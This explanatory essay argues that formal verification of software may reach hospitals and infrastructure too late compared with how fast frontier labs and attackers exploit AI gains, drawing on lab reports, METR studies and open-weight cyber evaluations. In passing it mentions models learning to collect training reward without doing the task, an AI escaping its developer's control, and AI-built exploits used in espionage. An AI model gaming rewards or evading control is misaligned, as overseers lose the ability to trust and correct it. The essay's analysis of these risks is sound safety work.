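# Slow spread of defensive verification against immediate use of AI capability gains

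## What is the argument about who can use AI gains first?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a stated specification for every input and state the proof covers. For decades it has been rare in ordinary software development because the proofs take so much skilled labour. AI systems that are good at mathematics and programming can now write such proofs, and some AI safety researchers see this as a way to replace the insecure software that hospitals, banks and power grids rely on before more powerful AI arrives. The same ability helps attackers find flaws in software and helps AI companies build better AI. The worry is that attackers and AI companies may benefit years before the people whom the proofs would protect.

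A frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, can use a new model on its own code the day training ends, because it owns the code and the computers and needs nobody else's permission. A hospital that wants safer infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, depends on more people. Somebody has to write down exactly what the pump's software must do, somebody has to prove that the software does it, and the maintainers of the code have to accept the result. The manufacturer then builds and tests a new release, a regulator may want to examine it, and the hospital has to take pumps off the wards to install it. A better model shortens the early steps, but it is much less clear that it shortens the later ones.

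### What a proof about software establishes

One small piece of the pump's software might be a function that keeps the dose rate within a limit. It takes the rate r that a nurse requests and the limit L that the pharmacy has set, both whole numbers:

cap(r, L) = r if r ≤ L, and L if r > L.

The specification, the precise statement of what the program must or must not do, has two clauses. For all whole numbers r and L:

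(a) cap(r, L) ≤ L;
(b) if r ≤ L, then cap(r, L) = r.

A tester would try a few pairs, say a request r of 5 and then of 12 against a limit L of 10, and infer the rest. A proof covers every pair by splitting them into two cases, r ≤ L and r > L. If r ≤ L, the function returns r, so (a) holds because r is at most L, and (b) holds because the answer is r. If r > L, the function returns L, which satisfies (a), and (b) doesn't apply because it covers only cases where r ≤ L.

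A proof checker, a small trusted program in systems such as Lean or Rocq, accepts a proof of this kind only if every step is valid. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the steps, so people can use a proof from an AI system they do not trust. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) put the size of the verifying program at 300 lines of Python, even for complex proofs. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which a person judges the short, readable statement and the formal system checks the long mechanical part.

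The guarantee then depends heavily on the short statement. Without clause (b), a function that always returns zero would meet the specification, and the hospital would own a pump that is proven safe but never delivers any drug. Even with clause (b), the proof assumes that the pharmacy entered L in the unit the pump expects. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by an advocate of the method, distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and the world, which stays open. An attacker may also learn a secret through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it draws, even though the program returns only correct results. Users still have to trust the checker, the processor and, unless someone has verified it, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions.

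Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that the only way to guarantee control over powerful AI systems is to build them to provably satisfy human requirements. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* urges extreme scepticism about such strong guarantees in the near term. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the demand for a proof because people might be wrong about how the real world works. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* also treats proofs about a neural network's own workings as a non-starter, and expresses hope for hardening ordinary infrastructure instead. For example, an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control might find it harder to take over if the power grid resisted intrusion. The dispute over timing is about this narrower hope.

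### Putting protection first

The case for pushing verification ahead draws on differential technological development, a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom doubted that anyone could block a feasible technology forever, but thought that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive ones. Meeting that condition would take a working defence rather than a design for one.

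Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* applies the same test to protection against biological weapons. Moulange's plan has three steps, which are to choose a field that matters, develop protective technology first, faster or further, and get that technology to defenders. "The tool isn't the defence," Moulange writes, because after a research group releases an AI model, vaccine developers may not need it, may not have heard of it, or may lose a month fitting it into their work. Moulange adds that some tools favour neither side. AI that designs proteins improves vaccines and pathogens about equally, so speeding up its development does little for defence in a field where attackers already have the advantage. Software differs from biology in one way that helps defenders, since a corrected program is as easy to copy as a malicious one, but somebody still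 has to test and install it.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the other people and organisations that could use it. The less time a protective plan has, the less diffusion it can count on. People with short timelines believe that AI able to transform the world or escape control will arrive within a few years. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) starts from this view and cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029.

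### The six premises

The argument that verification may come too late runs as follows:

1. One skill, in mathematics and code, serves AI research, attacks on software and proofs that software is correct.
2. Frontier labs can apply a gain in that skill to their own research at once.
3. Attackers can use it soon afterwards.
4. Proofs protect people only after wide adoption of the verified code.
5. That adoption takes years.
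6. Dangerous AI may arrive sooner.

Therefore a policy of favouring verification may deliver its protection too late.

Time zero is when a capability first exists. Attackers begin using it after the attack lag, A. Somebody finishes a proof or fix after the production lag, P, and getting it running on nearly all the systems that need it takes a further rollout time, R. Protection is then nearly complete at P + R. If A is shorter than P + R, some systems stay unprotected while attackers can exploit them, and the total of that time is the exposure. If dangerous AI arrives at time T, the rollout finishes beforehand only when P + R < T. Better AI could reduce P almost to zero, but the rollout would still finish too late wherever R alone is longer than T.

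All six premises are at least partly factual, so evidence could overturn any of them. There is good reason to expect that writing proofs, attacking systems and doing AI research share a skill. For example, a failed attempt to prove a program correct may reveal an input an attacker could use. But attacks also require knowledge of particular networks, and AI research requires judgement about which experiments to run. If developers could train a model that wrote excellent proofs but stayed poor at the other two tasks, the premise of a shared skill would be false and Bostrom's principle would be easy to apply. If they cannot, anyone who funds better AI mathematicians for defence also speeds up AI research and attacks.

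Moulange notes that pharmaceutical companies get the newest AI only after its developers have used it internally for months. The premise that AI labs benefit immediately also requires that this early access speeds up their research. A shortage of computing power for experiments or slow human review could prevent that. If models improved for a long time while the pace of the labs' research changed little, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

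How soon attackers can use a new capability depends on access. They may use a public model, steal a private one, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's supervision. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected access to the most powerful models to keep growing. The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance at a frontier lab and its wide availability. Labs can use that period for differential access, giving defenders earlier or better use of a capability than attackers have. The premise would fail if attackers regularly took longer to use new capabilities than defenders need to respond.

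The claim about wide adoption is partly true by logic, because a proof on a website does not protect a pump that runs last year's code, but it is too strong as worded. A hospital that installs a verified pump benefits immediately, whatever other hospitals do, and some programs underlie so many others that replacing one helps many people. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recounts a remark by a researcher in AI control, the study of how to keep untrusted AI systems in check, whose survival plan relied heavily on SSH, a standard tool for logging in to distant computers. If most of the danger ran through a few such programs, and their operators could update them centrally, protection would not have to wait for universal adoption.

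If verified code spread rapidly through important systems, that would refute the claim that adoption takes years. Past security improvements give some guide to the likely pace, though none of them had the help of today's AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because AI-generated code benefits from stronger checks and AI makes the difficult tools easier to use. Kleppmann may well be right about new code, but old code would remain on old machines until the people responsible agreed to replace it.

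Nobody can test in advance when dangerous AI will arrive, although evidence can change the estimate. The premise requires only an appreciable chance that it arrives soon. Goldhaber and Omohundro used the same reasoning to reach a more hopeful recommendation, that humanity must start preparing immediately if the probability of transformative AI by 2030 is above, say, 10%. A short deadline is a reason to start at once and also a reason to doubt that the work will be finished in time. Someone who expects decades of further development has little cause for that hurry or doubt, since a rollout of several years would finish early enough.

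### The exchange under "Provably Safe AI"

Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a favourable scenario for 2025. Groups would adapt an open-weight model to generate verified software and hardware, and the model would spread widely. Organisations would give it their documentation and code and get back provably secure replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. The vulnerabilities did not disappear on that schedule, and the scenario leaves out who would test, approve and install the replacements.

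In the discussion below the post, a commenter estimated that even with powerful AI assistance, the programme would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so most of it would not be finished by Aschenbrenner's dates. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the post, replied that if AI advanced that fast, AI systems would do most of the work, and that people could decide beforehand what they wanted built. The commenter accepted the automation argument but said that programmers and others would still have to change how they behave, and that large parts of the existing infrastructure, much of it physical, would need upgrading.

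Omohundro agreed that the human response was the main uncertainty. He thought it good news that programmers don't need to learn formal verification themselves, only to recognise its importance and have AI do it. He pointed to how quickly technology companies were building data centres, and to the reaction to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world. He also suspected that the big changes would not come until AI had started to cause disasters.

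This answers the worry about programmers better than the worry about equipment. An AI system can save a programmer from having to learn Lean, but it can't as easily save a hospital from having to take its pumps out of service. The comparison with data centres is also weak, because companies built those expecting to profit, while a hospital that replaces working equipment spends money now to guard against an attack that may never come. If the change comes only after a disaster, people will have been harmed before they are protected, as the commenter feared. These objections don't rule out the post's more modest plan to prepare specifications, tools and small demonstration networks in advance, so that installation can begin as soon as the public demands it.

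Even the preparation may be slow. Another participant, with experience in cryptography, recalled that the field had taken decades to formally define concepts that seemed much simpler, and could not see where Omohundro's optimism came from. A third, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, offered to bet against several of the post's projects, and staked $10,000 against an opponent's $1,000 that nobody would formally verify the design of an unpickable mechanical lock and make at least three of the locks by the end of 2026. Months later, the opponent put the chance of success below 10%. The opponent had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months, but none had.

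## How soon do mathematical and coding gains speed up AI research inside the labs?

Early access to a new model speeds up a lab's research only if the skills used to write proofs also help with AI research and nothing else limits the work. There is good evidence that proof writing and AI research require overlapping skills. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because most of the figures come from the labs and measure the amount of code rather than discoveries.

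### One skill with several uses

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward whenever it succeeds. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. The method suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, for example by running tests on a program or passing a mathematical proof to a checker such as Lean. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so a lab can run enormous numbers of them.

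Success on long tasks depends heavily on how well the model breaks the problem into parts, chooses an approach, works out why an approach failed and remembers what it has already tried. When a model writes a proof, it proposes a step, and Lean either accepts the step or returns an error. When it looks for a security flaw, it guesses an input that might break the program, runs the program and studies any crash. Similarly, in research engineering, which means building and running the code for AI experiments, the model changes a training program, measures whether the change helped and repairs whatever it broke. Because these jobs use similar skills, practice at one tends to help with the others.

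Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports rapid advances across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research in the labs' unreleased models. A skill shared by these fields would make the gains arrive together, but so could larger models and more training data. Mills also reports that models learn during training to collect the reward without doing the job. Lean is harder to fool than an ordinary set of tests, but a model can still prove a badly worded statement.

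Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, divide AI research into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. These exercises may not teach taste, because a computer can't grade a research idea as soon as someone has it. Fist and colleagues warn that gains on checkable problems may not transfer to messier ones, but they do see signs that models' taste is improving. Models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. But success was still measured by a score, so the result is weaker evidence about research that has no such measure.

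### From a finished model to the lab's own research

Before a new model can contribute to a lab's research, the lab has to give its staff or existing AI agents access and set aside computing power that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Its engineers then have to connect the model to the company's code, give it permission to run experiments and build the software that lets many copies work together. These steps can take time, but the lab controls all of them and does not have to wait for procurement, certification or outside maintainers.

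Outside testing does not necessarily delay internal use either. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that labs used in their own research. A lab could therefore use a model to develop its successor before any outsider had tested the original model.

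Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff made heavy use of a model the company does not plan to release. They used it for coding, long tasks and generating data, and Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. By November, according to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but the labs' published mathematics supports the claim, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented and that was made with an unreleased version of Claude. Mills adds that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they did, the labs would keep the research benefits while hospitals and software maintainers waited for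 whatever the labs chose to share.

Safety concerns can slow the labs down too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Delaying a release mainly postpones public access, since the lab may keep using the model itself. Mills also reports that Anthropic postponed part of the training of a recent model. That does more to slow internal research, because staff can't use a model the company hasn't trained.

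### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it so that a proof checker can verify every step, including the many that mathematicians skip as obvious. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community project to formalise a proof of the theorem in Lean, and he expected it to take years.

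Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had finished the formal proof in 11 days. Anthropic says dozens of agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision, shared the work. They ran on an unreleased, general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and were connected through software based on Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This is some of the best evidence that mathematics and programming draw on a shared skill, because Anthropic used a general model and ordinary programming software for one of the hardest formal proofs anyone had attempted.

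The first attempts failed. After some early progress, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic succeeded after moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. An agent can split a theorem that is too hard, and other agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. The platform also stores statements separately from their proofs, so Lean has less to recheck when one proof changes. It gives each statement a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it.

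Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in which AI agents began work on the proof on 7 August. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed another one to three weeks for a major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. The agents completed the proof on 17 August, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. Lean and two independent checking programs accepted it.

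People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional remarks about priorities during the run, but the agents also drew on decades of human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's community library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, including Buzzard's. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges, and noted that Claude had taken an older route than the modern proof he was formalising himself. Most of the code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. A finished proof therefore still needs work before others can adopt it, even among mathematicians who want formal proofs.

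A second run in November showed how much a model's setup affects its results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output and a seventh of the length. The agents used general programming tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher steered them. They also had a big head start, because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements leading to the theorem, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The fall from 11 days to about 29 hours therefore overstates how much the model improved.

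Anthropic's November team also ran out of memory, disk space or processing power when it put about 100 agents on a single machine, and engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the agents' runs. They solved this by giving each agent its own lightweight virtual machine. Integration work like this delays a lab's use of a new model, though engineers who control the machines can try another arrangement without asking anyone outside the company. Neither run directly measured AI research, where a result may take weeks of computation and no checker can confirm that an idea was worth testing.

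### Lines of code and estimates by staff

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share was more than 80% in May 2026, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief on the company's share-offering documents, reports that the share was more than 90% in September and that code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

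A jump from eight to 45 between neighbouring quarters is not good evidence of a fivefold rise in useful work. The two figures may count different things, and programmers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for code that they would never have written themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that estimated the human effort behind OpenAI's Codex repository, similarly warns that the hours people would have needed overstate the real gain in productivity, because some AI-written code would have taken far too much effort to write by hand. Anthropic has also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is closer to a measure of research than a count of lines is, but a share of the work doesn't show how much faster the research is going.

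Staff estimates are lower than the code counts. In an internal Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI. Outside the company, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs it.

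Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about earlier research on such misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the value they added. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, criticises the company's reliance on staff surveys for the same reason.

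### Controlled studies

A controlled study can avoid this problem by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and timing both. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer, though the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed greatly since then, so this result is out of date.

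METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back some tasks for the same reason.

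These trials measured programming on open-source projects with 2025 tools. They can't settle how fast a frontier lab does research with its unreleased models in late 2026, but they give a strong reason to distrust self-reports. Labs could run better experiments on themselves, for example by giving some research teams a new model a few weeks before others and comparing their progress.

### From more code to more research

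Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much research Anthropic's extra code had bought. In the simplest version of the calculation, M is the factor by which code output has grown and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If nothing but coding has become faster, each researcher's total output has grown by the factor

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Eight times as much code therefore produces a little under three times as much research output, because half the work, such as reading, planning and interpreting results, goes no faster.

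The simple formula assumes a certain degree to which extra code can substitute for other work. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, researchers would move the time they saved on coding into that other work. It had taken half their time, so they could at most double it, and code output would also have at most doubled. Because code output actually rose eightfold, Kwa concludes that coding does not depend so strictly on the rest of the job. Across a wide range of more plausible assumptions, U stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

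That stability is partly luck, because the assumption matters least when M is close to 7.4. With the later figure of 45, the same equations give values from about 3.7 to 12 over the same range. The estimate also falls if AI writes wordier code. Early evidence suggested that programmers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, and adjusting for this lowers U to about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

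Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI agents have automated most of a lab's internal research if the lab would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By Kwa's central estimate, Anthropic already meets this test, because each researcher would produce only 40% as much without AI, while losing half the staff would leave about half of the company's research labour.

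### Computing power and slow experiments

More research labour speeds up AI progress less than proportionally, because AI researchers learn mostly from experiments. If a training run occupies thousands of chips for two weeks, a faster programmer can start it sooner but still has to wait two weeks for the result. A lab with several times as many good ideas may just have a longer queue for the same chips. The Decoder reports that human code review has also already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. If AI did half of a job instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole job could be at most twice as fast.

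Kwa uses a softer version of this limit, which he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt. If U is the growth in each researcher's output and C is the growth in computing power, the pace of research grows by

S = U^0.55 × C^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, C is 1 and a U of 2.83 gives an S of about 1.8. A tenfold rise in each researcher's output would make research only about 3.5 times as fast. Anthropic similarly judged in April 2026 that the effect of AI was well short of a lasting doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and that the gain was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

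Those who expect automated research to accelerate reply that computing power is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which alone would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while U reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. Better models might also need fewer chips for each discovery. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, both of which they call speculative. AI agents could improve the algorithms that train their successors, or generate data from which later models learn more efficiently. The researchers also accept that rapid improvement from software alone may never happen.

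Leaders of the labs are more confident. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on systems that could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Fist and colleagues cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. These leaders have seen the unreleased models, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also run companies whose value depends on rapid progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall from energy or chip shortages unlikely because progress has not visibly flattened so far. This argument is rather weak, since a limit may not be visible before a lab reaches it.

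The disagreement is largely about whether clever reasoning can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula it can to some extent, so more research labour always helps a little. If each advance instead required a fixed amount of experimentation, the supply of chips would soon limit the rate of progress. Measurements of the models are not yet enough to settle which view is right. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues add that even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress if ideas became harder to find.

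On this evidence, labs begin using a new model almost instantly, but their research takes longer to speed up. That speed-up depends on software like Prove2Me, people who can review the output, and chips to run the experiments. The argument about verification requires only a modest speed-up, though. At 1.8 times its old pace, a lab would complete five years' worth of progress in less than three years. By then, a hospital replacing its pumps over five years would be little more than halfway through.

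## How soon do the same gains reach attackers?

Attackers can use a new model as soon as they have access to it, without waiting for AI research to speed up. Three dates matter for any dangerous capability. First, a lab has a model that can carry out an attack, perhaps without anyone outside the lab knowing. Later, a well-resourced state or criminal group can use that model or a similar one, and eventually anybody can download one. The attack lag, A, runs from when the lab first has the capability to when a given attacker can use it, so it is usually shorter for an intelligence service than for an amateur.

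### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic describe Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, for example to take control of the computer running it. According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release.

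The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners for two weeks, then published the weights for anyone to download. Fasano and colleagues judged that it was also strong at building exploits on its own. It produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anyone could therefore download a roughly comparable model about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

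Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps to look at other tests. Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 seems to have been closer to the frontier at building exploits, which is only part of an attack, than at carrying out whole attacks.

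It is harder to say when a state or a large criminal group could first use a private model like Mythos Preview. Such a group might steal the weights or pose as a legitimate customer, and neither the group nor the victim has much reason to disclose it. For a private model, A could be anything from almost nothing to the full five months, plus however long the lab had the model before announcing it. Attackers can use a publicly sold model as early as the day of its release. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites Anthropic's report on the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, in which the attackers used Claude Code, a commercial product.

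### How far downloadable models trail

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can reach only through a service the developer controls. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

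AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

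The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February in security skills, but only one from the previous December in overall ability. Its lag behind the frontier was therefore about two months shorter in hacking than overall.

Those tests came too early to show how quickly open models would match the big advances of spring 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later comparison on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became downloadable in November and performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

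Some estimates of open models' lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's security index and places GLM-5.3 at the far end of AISI's range. An earlier joint test by the British and American institutes found a large gap on difficult exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, and that Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks of various abilities and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results may be a better guide to unfamiliar tasks.

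Estimates for general ability are mostly shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights were released. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. Several other flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Amazon's Ergo at 175.

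Raschka's release-day figures give the shortest wait, because any ability slightly beyond the new open model's won't be available until the next one is released. The figures also count from the closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For attackers who rely on free downloads, a reasonable estimate is four to seven months after the closed model's release. Any time the lab had the capability before that release adds to A.

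### Filtering the training data

Moonshot tried to lengthen the lag for one kind of skill by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

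The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, which could matter in a long attack. But attackers can choose another model. By Moonshot's count, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so one company's restraint did little to reduce the capability available to them.

The result also supports the premise that one skill serves several purposes. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and it remained good at attacking software even without the most relevant training. Moonshot might have weakened that ability more by leaving out such training earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it probably kept much of what K3 had already learned.

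### The adaptation buffer

The idea of an adaptation buffer comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner argued that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so more and more people can build it, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to prevent this permanently. Toner favored treating the spread as likely and using the delay before it happens to prepare.

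The attack lag can be shorter or longer than the buffer. A spy who steals a model may attack before the buffer ends, while a disorganised gang may take months to start using a model it downloaded for free.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explained why there is a buffer. When computation becomes cheaper or algorithms need less of it, more developers can afford a given capability, and each developer gets a better model for the same money. They call these the access effect and the performance effect. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

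Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a model, a smaller developer spends $100 million, and the cost of any given capability falls to a third each year. The smaller developer can afford the leader's present capability once its cost has fallen tenfold, after

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The old capability has spread, and the leader has new ones that the smaller developer cannot yet afford.

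Lags in 2026 are much shorter than two years. Followers may be closer to the leader in spending than the example assumes, and they can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. Each new capability starts another buffer of a few months before followers catch up. A hospital that needs five years to replace its pumps would go through many of these buffers before it finished.

### Two factoring records in sixteen days

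RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. It relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that produce it when multiplied. Anyone who factors the number in a public key can read the messages the key protects or forge its owner's signature. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a public list of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits, since 2020.

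That record fell twice in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The engineers used otherwise idle machines and did not need a maintainer, customer or regulator to accept the result.

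Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such processors. The work needed to factor a number n by the standard method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes more than ten billion times as much. The records therefore threaten old, short keys but leave 2,048-bit keys well out of reach. Lu and Weis were also breaking numbers published for that purpose, using computing power that most criminals lack. Still, two engineers and their agents made every remaining 1,024-bit key less safe, and each owner now has to find and replace their own keys separately.

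### One weak system against full coverage

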